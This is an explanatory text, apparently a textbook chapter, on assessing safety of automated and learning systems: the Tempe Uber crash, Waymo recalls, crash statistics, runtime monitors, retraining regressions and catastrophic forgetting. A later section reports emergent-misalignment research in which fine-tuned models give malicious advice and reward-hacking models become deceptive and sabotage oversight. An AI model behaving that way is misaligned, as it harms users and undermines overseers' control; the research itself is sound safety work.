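Errors also come in clusters, because the cause of one error, perhaps a pedestrian's dark coat or a low sun, is usually still there in the next image. Suppose the software examines ten images a second and overlooks a visible pedestrian in one image out of 10,000. It examines 36,000 images an hour, so with a pedestrian always in view it would make 3.6 such errors an hour. If the errors were independent, they would hardly matter. The software would almost certainly see the pedestrian a tenth of a second later, and the chance of overlooking the same person ten times in a row would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. If they cluster, the same average could come from one error lasting five seconds, or 50 images, about every 14 hours, and a car at 45 mph travels 100 meters in five seconds.

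### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's records and published a second-by-second account.

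The sensors worked. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still more than 100 meters away. The software then labeled her and predicted her path as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
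| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software didn't predict this until she was in front of the car. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It couldn't work out her speed or direction from a single position, so it often treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict a path, it predicted that she would go straight ahead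 in the lane next to the car's, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software disregarded them unless they were already in the car's way.

At 1.5 seconds the planner chose a path around her. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that to work, and the system recognized an emergency. It then did not respond for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not warn the operator that the delay had begun.

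After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within set limits. It could slow the car by at most 7 meters per second each second, and it had to build up to that gradually. Stopping from 45 mph within these limits takes about 42 meters, a distance the car would cover in just over two seconds at that speed. Only 0.2 seconds remained, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The system was not programmed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

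### Which mistakes were perception errors

The perception error was that the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Even this error was partly a gap in the requirements, since the NTSB attributed it to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The rest of the software's behavior followed from people's decisions to discard an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to wait one second in an emergency, and not to brake hard for a collision that the car couldn't avoid. If the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions, it could have detected that she was moving steadily toward the car's lane, even without classifying her. A more accurate classifier would probably have prevented this crash, but the same sequence could have happened with another object that it couldn't classify consistently.

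Uber had also set its system to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have done worse on the road, though any impact would probably have been much slower than the actual 39 mph.

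That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road. It considered her distraction a typical effect of supervising a machine that seldom needs help. It also criticized Uber for removing the second operator from each car and rarely checking on the one who remained.

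After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available again and put a second operator back in the car. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but this was the company's own claim about one crash it already knew about when it changed the software.

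### The operational design domain

The makers of an automated vehicle define its operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which it is meant to work. The domain is like the precondition in a proof, because the makers promise nothing about the vehicle's behavior outside it.

Uber limited its cars in Tempe to city and rural roads it had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow. The software would not start outside the mapped area, and operators were responsible for watching the weather. The crash happened within these limits, on a test route that the fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The limits specified the roads and the weather, but not everything a person might do on those roads.

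Any usable list will have such gaps. For example, a domain that includes "California freeways" also includes the rolling roadblock. Police officers sometimes clear a stretch of freeway by zigzagging slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. When he first saw one, he was confused but guessed that he should slow down and stay behind. In November 2026, a driverless taxi from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tried to drive past one and went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

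A car can also leave its domain on a road it normally uses, if that road floods. In April 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo explained that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car had perceived the hazard but made the wrong decision about it. Waymo first narrowed the domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when they might flood, while its engineers worked on the software.

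Developers look for rare situations before release by simulating scenarios, which language models can now write. Zheng and colleagues warn that these models generate objects in impossible arrangements, so people often have to check the results. They also argue that testers should measure coverage by the combinations of objects, movements and surroundings they have tested. An older measure, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, has little connection with how many defects the tests find. Better coverage will expose more surprises, but testers still have to think of each thing to include in the combinations, such as a rolling roadblock.

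### What Waymo's recalls reveal

When a US carmaker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it files a recall report, even if the repair is a software update that the cars download. Waymo's reports from 2025 and 2026 describe how its software went wrong in traffic. Waymo wrote them itself, so they may be more favorable to the company than an outside investigation would be.

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software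 sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and moved the car to clear the way.

This regression arose from a combination of parts. Someone testing the new prediction method by itself might have found it more accurate than the old one. The fix made staying still for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, 2025, and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

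Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The regulator is trying to find out whether those later incidents have a different cause from the one Waymo repaired.

On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Human drivers would have made different mistakes at those cones, and many would have made none.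 Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so when one makes a mistake at a particular place, the others are likely to make it too. The twelve entries are therefore closer to two independent failures than to twelve.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and changed the software in June. The new version was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and allowed its remote staff to help more. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

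Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes another eight times. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that on November 6 Waymo restricted where the cars could go, but three more drove into a coned-off construction area on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents. At the end of November it still had no final remedy for its 4,488 cars. The restriction had helped only where Waymo knew about the danger in advance, because the cars still had to recognize closures that weren't on the map.

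A second recall that month resembles the Tempe crash. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly when a police officer directing traffic signaled it to stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been out of sight. Waymo found that the software didn't reliably retain an officer's command once the officer was out of view. Uber's system had similarly discarded Herzberg's past positions, which it needed and could not recover from its latest sensor data. Waymo completed an update for this on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

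Zheng and colleagues observe that failures of such systems often come from poor priorities or poor coordination between parts, even when no single part is faulty. The school buses and the flooded road fit this description. The cars had detected both the bus and the water, which suggests a limit to what better image classification can achieve.

### How many miles are enough

The 3/r rule for failure-free tests also works for miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used this reasoning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to ask how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. For human drivers in the United States they took a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, so the distance is:

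```
3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death
```

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to support the claim that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, would take far longer. The random variation in a count of n deaths is about √n, so the cars would have to cause about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock found that the distance needed ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what is being tested. They concluded that test driving alone can't show that the cars are safe before companies release them.

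Companies released driverless cars anyway. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is close to 275 million, but the rule also requires that no deaths occur over the whole distance and that nobody changes the software, and Waymo has changed it many times. The human death rate also covers all American roads, including rural ones where Waymo doesn't operate. Average drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a lower count to mean much. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

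Crashes with injuries are much more common, so the evidence about them is stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95 percent, or 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. A count as low as three could be partly due to luck, but even if the long-run average were nearly nine, the rate would still be about 85 percent lower.

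Those are Waymo's figures about its own product, and they depend on how it estimates the crash rate of human drivers. People don't report every minor crash, so Waymo adjusts the police count of injury crashes upward to allow for unreported ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made a separate comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 reports involving automated vehicles met that standard, because companies must report even trivial contact.

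On this basis, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

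Critics object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average American car, which may be old and have a distracted driver. They argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking (Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) summarizes their case). The objection matters to someone choosing between a Waymo and a new car with a careful driver, but less to a city deciding whether to allow Waymos on its streets, because they will share those streets with average drivers.

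There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers as a group on the city streets where they operate. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars kept entering construction zones, so it doesn't show how safe they are there. It also doesn't apply to other companies, which don't have to publish their driverless mileage, or to places with long snowy winters, since none of the five areas has them.

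A low crash rate also doesn't mean that the cars do only what their makers intended. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing adds nothing to the crash count. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such summary figures can serve as publicity and make rare situations seem less important. Somebody judging the cars needs the crash rate to estimate the harm so far, and the incidents without crashes to learn what the software may do in less lucky circumstances.

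### Monitors and safe fallbacks

If nobody can prove that the main driving software is safe, engineers can add a runtime monitor. This is a simpler component that checks the system as it runs and switches to a safe fallback when the system violates a set condition. Engineers hope the monitor and the fallback are small enough to prove correct, whatever the rest of the software does.

For example, a monitor might make sure that the car can always stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle:

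```
continue only if:  gap ≥ v × t + v² / (2 × b)
```

Here v is the car's speed, t is the longest it could take for the brakes to act if the monitor decides to use them at its next check, and b is how quickly they slow the car. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking starts, if it doesn't speed up in that time, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), with a half-second delay and brakes that slow the car by 7 meters per second each second, the gap must be at least 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 meters.

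The proof works like the one for binary search, with "the car can still stop in time" as the invariant. The invariant is true when the car sets off. At each check, the monitor leaves the main software in full control if the invariant will still be true at the next check. Otherwise, the monitor applies the brakes while there is still enough room. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, even if the neural network that plans its route is completely wrong.

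This guarantee depends on several assumptions. The brakes have to work as well as the formula assumes. If a wet road halves their effect, the car needs 67 meters to stop, and if it starts braking at 38.6 meters, it hits the obstacle at about 32 mph. The obstacle must not move toward the car. Allowing for a pedestrian who might run into the road at any moment would keep the car at walking pace on most streets, so the designers have to make some assumption about how people behave. The monitor also has to run on time and have control of the brakes.

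Above all, the gap has to be correct. If the monitor gets it from the same perception software as the planner, and that software fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor measures the distance to whatever is behind her. The formula then allows the car to continue. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a road with no pedestrian on it. The emergency check in Uber's system had this weakness. It relied on the same labels and predictions as the planner, so it detected the danger only when the planner's path around Herzberg had failed.

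A monitor with its own sensors and software can catch such mistakes, as Volvo's braking system did in most of the simulations. Suppose the main perception software misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor, being simpler, misses one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only one pedestrian in a million. If the monitor relies on the main perception software, it misses the same pedestrians, and the figure stays at one in 10,000. Most real designs will be somewhere in between, because separate systems, like separately written programs, tend to fail on the same inputs. Using sensors with different weaknesses helps, since a radar still works in darkness that affects a camera.

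An extra monitor also raises more false alarms, and needless braking is dangerous in traffic. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Uber introduced the one-second delay to solve a real problem, but the delay relied on an operator who got no warning.

The fallback must also be safe. Stopping is usually a good choice on a quiet street, but a car stopped in a fast freeway lane or on a railroad crossing is a hazard. A human can serve as the fallback only if they have time to react. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Remote staff can help a car that has already stopped and doesn't know what to do, but they can't be expected to prevent a collision a second away.

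Zheng and colleagues propose that monitors should also check whether the system's own assumptions still hold, for example whether a sensor has deteriorated or the surroundings have become unlike anything in training. The system could then slow down, stay within a smaller area, ask a person for help, or switch to more cautious software. Waymo's June update did something similar by making cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. But a car has to detect a possible problem before it can respond cautiously, and the later incidents show how difficult that is. Much of what Zheng and colleagues describe is still being researched, and a detector for unfamiliar situations is usually a statistical model that can itself be wrong.

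### Robots off the road

Robots that work in homes, on farms or on rough ground go through the same loop from sensing to action as cars, but they have fewer fixed features to rely on. Engineers can put a road's lanes, signs and rules into a map and a specification, but a kitchen has none of these, and furniture varies from one kitchen to the next. "Paved roads at up to 45 mph" describes an operational design domain fairly well, while "family homes" doesn't specify whether a toddler might be on the floor or a glass table in the way.

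It is also harder to set a standard for a robot that works in homes or fields than for a driverless car. Regulators can compare a driverless car with human drivers because police have recorded crashes for decades and there are estimates of how many miles people drive. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often people knock over a lamp or step on a pet per hour of housework. Results from one home or field may also be a poor guide to another, so a developer who wants to estimate a failure rate has to test the robot in many places as well as for many hours.

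Fallbacks are also less simple. A wheeled robot on level ground can usually stop, but a two-legged one may fall, possibly onto a person, if it cuts power to its motors. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely freeze or let go. It first has to find a clear, level surface to put the pan on, using the same perception that may have just failed.

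## Judging a system that goes on learning after release

If a system changes its own parameters as people use it, the version in use is no longer the version that was tested. For example, an email filter might count how often each word has appeared in spam and in wanted mail. On Monday it delivers a message containing "invoice" to the inbox. During the week the user marks twenty fake invoices as spam, and on Friday the filter sends a real invoice to the junk folder, even though no programmer has changed the code and the learning worked as designed.

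If a spam filter keeps learning after release, Monday's test results describe the filter only as it was on Monday. The 3/r rule assumes the software doesn't change, and a proof about one set of weights doesn't apply to another. How the filter changes also depends on data nobody has seen yet, some of which may come from spammers trying to mislead it.

An assessor can instead test the learning procedure by running it on many invented histories and testing the resulting versions. But if each day brings one of ten kinds of data, there are 10³⁰ possible histories for a 30-day month, far too many to test. The assessor can guarantee more when very little can change. Suppose a filter gives each message a spam score by a fixed rule and learns only the cutoff, which must stay between 0.8 and 0.95. Whatever it learns, a message with a score below 0.8 will reach the inbox and one with a score above 0.95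 won't, so only the messages in between are in doubt. A neural network that can adjust millions of weights has no such simple limits.

### Continuous learning and periodic retraining

In continuous learning, the running system updates itself, perhaps after every example, and nobody checks the new version before it acts. In periodic retraining, developers collect data, train a new version separately, test it and release it. Its parameters then stay fixed until the next release.

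Many spam filters and phone keyboards learn continuously, and systems that choose advertisements or recommend videos often update within hours because the items on offer change quickly. Mistakes in these systems usually do little harm. Where mistakes are more serious, developers mostly retrain periodically. Waymo's recall reports, for example, describe dated software releases. Developers of large language models also generally keep the weights fixed after release and train the next version separately.

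Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a system goes on learning after release. A chatbot may store notes about a user and add them to later prompts, so its answers change although its weights don't. A supplier may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. An assessor therefore has to ask what can change, and whether anybody tests the changed system before people rely on it.

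### What a frozen system loses

Evidence about a frozen system stays valid only while the world stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 percent of familiar images and 55 percent of unfamiliar ones, and new vehicles, clothes and street furniture make another 5 percent of images unfamiliar each year. After four years, 20 percent of images are unfamiliar, and accuracy has fallen from 95 percent to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87 percent, although the classifier's weights have not changed. Accuracy can fall much faster where opponents adapt, as in spam and fraud.

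Some systems also have to adapt within minutes, before any developer could retrain them. The X-15, an American rocket plane of the 1960s, was one. A bomber released it at 45,000 feet. It could then climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for its tail surfaces to push against, and return to dense air at several times the speed of sound. The third of the three X-15s that NASA and the Air Force flew had a control system, the MH-96, that adjusted itself in flight.

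The quantity it adjusted was the gain, which determines how far the tail surfaces move to correct a given error in the aircraft's rotation. A simplified formula shows why no single gain suits the whole flight:

```
new error = (1 − gain × effectiveness) × old error
```

Effectiveness is how strongly the control surfaces turn the aircraft, and it rises as the air gets denser. If gain times effectiveness is 0.5, each correction halves the error. If the aircraft descends until the product is 2.5, each correction reverses the error and makes it 1.5 times as large, so the aircraft's swings keep growing.

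NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 found a suitable gain without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. Across 65 flights, this made the aircraft better than the other two X-15s at leaving and re-entering the atmosphere. The system worked despite changes its designers hadn't planned for, including a coating that made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other. Pilots usually didn't notice when an electronic part failed, partly because the gain compensated. They did miss some familiar cues, such as the nose dropping as the aircraft slowed, because a separate feature kept the aircraft's attitude fixed unless the pilot commanded a change.

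### The loss of the third X-15

On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams took off on his seventh X-15 flight. About a minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to spark, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft had drifted 15 degrees off its heading by the time it peaked at 266,000 feet, and it was soon pointing at right angles to its path as it descended. Ground controllers had no display of its heading and told him he was in "real good shape". At 230,000 feet, the aircraft went into a spin at five times the speed of sound.

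Adams came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive, with enough height to recover. Then the MH-96 began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The oscillation prevented the system from lowering the gain as the air grew denser. The forces on the aircraft passed 15 times gravity, and it broke up less than five minutes after launch, killing Adams.

The original accident board blamed Adams's failure to notice the drift on distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. It also concluded that the adaptive system had caused the breakup. NASA reopened the case decades later, and Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, put more weight on the organization and the design. Managers had not required tests of the experiment's equipment under flight conditions. People on the ground had clear enough warning signs to abort the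 mission, and doing so would very likely have saved the aircraft. Adams's main instrument had two modes, and he seems to have mistaken one for the other. He also forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

The adaptation removed the last good chance of surviving the accident, though it didn't start it. The weakness was already known from two earlier flights, when large commands caused the part that set the gain to raise it too high, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In its 1971 report, NASA partly blamed the way engineers had added the MH-96 to an existing mechanical system, in which the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. A self-adjusting system installed differently might not have failed this way.

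*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That is somewhat reassuring, though it doesn't show how many such vehicles have flown. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, researchers turned toward adaptive systems designed to remain stable after hard lessons about trading stability for performance. The MH-96, the X-15's adaptive controller, adjusted only a few numbers within fixed limits, yet it still had a dangerous state after 64 flights.

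### The regressions behind an average

Periodic retraining gives developers a chance to test each version, but the usual test result can hide a lot. Suppose a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test images rises from 90 to 92 percent after an update:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
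| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 500 errors and introduced 300 regressions. The two accuracy figures show only the net gain of 200, which could also come from 200 fixes and no regressions, or from 1,000 fixes and 800 regressions. To count the regressions, developers have to compare the two versions' results image by image.

It also matters which images the regressions affect. Suppose 400 of the images show people in wheelchairs, and the old version got 360 of them right. If 200 of the 300 regressions are among these images, and none of the fixes are, the new version gets 160 right. Its accuracy for wheelchair users has fallen from 90 to 40 percent, while its average accuracy has risen. Users who had learned when to trust the old version will also trust the new one in cases it now gets wrong.

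Sijie Yan and colleagues called such regressions "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They reduced the number of flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right. Combining several networks also helped. Neither method guarantees that no flips will occur.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of the commercial language model GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 percent of the time and the June version 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to follow a request to reason step by step. The cheaper GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over the same period. A customer who had built a product on the March version of GPT-4 would have needed their own tests to discover the decline.

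### Catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network trains on new material alone, it can lose most of what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after training a small network to add 1 to single-digit numbers and then to add 2. The network learned the second set easily, but even one round of that training ruined its answers to the first.

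A unit with two weights is enough to show the cause:

```
output = w1 × a + w2 × b

old task:   a = 1, b = 1, correct output 2
learned:    w1 = 1, w2 = 1

new task:   a = 1, b = 0, correct output 3
learned:    w1 = 3, w2 = 1

old task again:   3 + 1 = 4, which is wrong
```

Because b is 0 in the new task, changing w2 doesn't affect the answer, so training doesn't change it. But the weights 3 and −1 would work for both tasks, and training finds them if developers mix old examples with the new ones, which is the most common remedy. Developers can also penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or freeze part of the network.

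Mixing in old examples preserves only the abilities that somebody thought to include. A system that learns continuously is especially likely to lose others, because its data arrives in whatever order events happen. A car that spends a dry summer learning from its own images gets no practice with snow. A later correction may also fail, because networks that keep learning gradually lose the ability to adapt to anything new, according to research cited in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026).

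### Training on one task, changes in another

Further training can make a model forget abilities, but it can also add behavior that has no obvious connection with the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Comparison models trained on matched data did not show it.

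Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave the copies 44 prompts. A grading model counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers produced misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

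The team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Rewarding wrong answers made this model misaligned too, so the misalignment didn't depend on copying examples from another model that had been told to give wrong answers.

The rates vary too much between experiments to give one figure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a large open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. But Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, though these models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already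 slightly misaligned before training or had become slightly incoherent after it.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by "personas". A model trained on an enormous amount of text learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Training it to give bad advice could strengthen a general tendency to write as a villain would, because that is an easy way to produce bad advice of any kind. To test this, they used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. Ten strongly influenced misalignment, most of all one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed them.

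In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination. Experiments that turn a feature up and down are better evidence than a correlation, but they don't establish that the persona is the whole explanation.

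It is less clear how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by training on about 200 harmless examples. Rao and colleagues at first saw another model, Qwen2.5-14B, recover even faster, after 40 examples of good financial advice, and further training on bad examples then had little effect. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They confirmed that emergent misalignment happens, but consider it less robust than earlier work had claimed. An assessor shouldn't assume that brief training on good examples has repaired a model.

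The effect may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it was stronger on some questions than others, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly. Researchers chose the bad data in these experiments, so no deployed system had drifted into this state by itself. But someone who retrains a model on programming and retests it only on programming would miss a change like the one Betley and colleagues found.

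### Controlling the changes

The simplest control is to freeze the system. The assessor should then check that everything is frozen, including stored notes and the version a supplier provides. Freezing suits a system whose surroundings change slowly, but someone still has to keep measuring its accuracy on recent data to find out when it is out of date.

Developers can also retest every version before release, comparing it with the old one case by case and including some tests far from the subject of the update. This is easy for a classifier with a stored collection of labeled images, but much harder for a car that needs millions of miles to show a low crash rate. Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If a useless update has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so developers need fresh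 test cases from time to time. For a system that learns continuously, they can let a copy do the learning, test the copy at intervals, and put it to use only if it passes, which turns continuous learning into frequent periodic retraining.

Regulators face the same problem with medical devices, since a manufacturer that improves its software may need permission again. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and covers devices that use AI. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the parts of a plan in the version of December 2024:

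1. the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them
3. an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's original application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, which is particularly useful for devices designed to evolve (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). Some changes still need a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

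Suppose a program looks for tumors in scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new models of scanner, but not a new use such as looking for fractures. If the plan requires only that average accuracy not fall, the update with 300 regressions passes. A better plan would limit how many tumors the new version can miss that the old one found, set a minimum accuracy for each patient group and scanner type, and keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse in hospitals than in the tests.

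## Judging a system that rewrites its own code

A system that keeps learning usually changes only its parameters. One that rewrites its own code can also change how it learns, which tools it uses, and the checks that stop bad changes. An assessor can't examine versions that don't exist yet, so the assessment depends mainly on the gate, the procedure that determines whether a proposed change takes effect. The gate may require a proof that the change is an improvement, or only good test results.

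### Programs that write their own instructions

Self-modifying code is an old and ordinary technique. Web browsers usually run the programs in web pages through a just-in-time compiler, which writes new machine instructions into memory while the program runs. Some programs also rewrite themselves to hide what they do from anyone inspecting them.

Three lines are enough to show the difficulty:

```
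1:  x = 5
2:  replace line 3 with "x = x − 1"
3:  x = x + 1
```

The final value of x is 4, but anyone who reasons from this text alone will conclude that it is 6. Most methods of proof depend on the text staying fixed. The proof of binary search, for example, relied on the loop containing the same instructions on every pass.

In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a method that drops this assumption by treating instructions as data in memory. The precondition of each step must then include the instruction that is about to run. For line 3, the precondition is "x is 5, and line 3 contains x = x − 1", which line 2 makes true. The postcondition is "x is 4". They checked their proofs in Coq.

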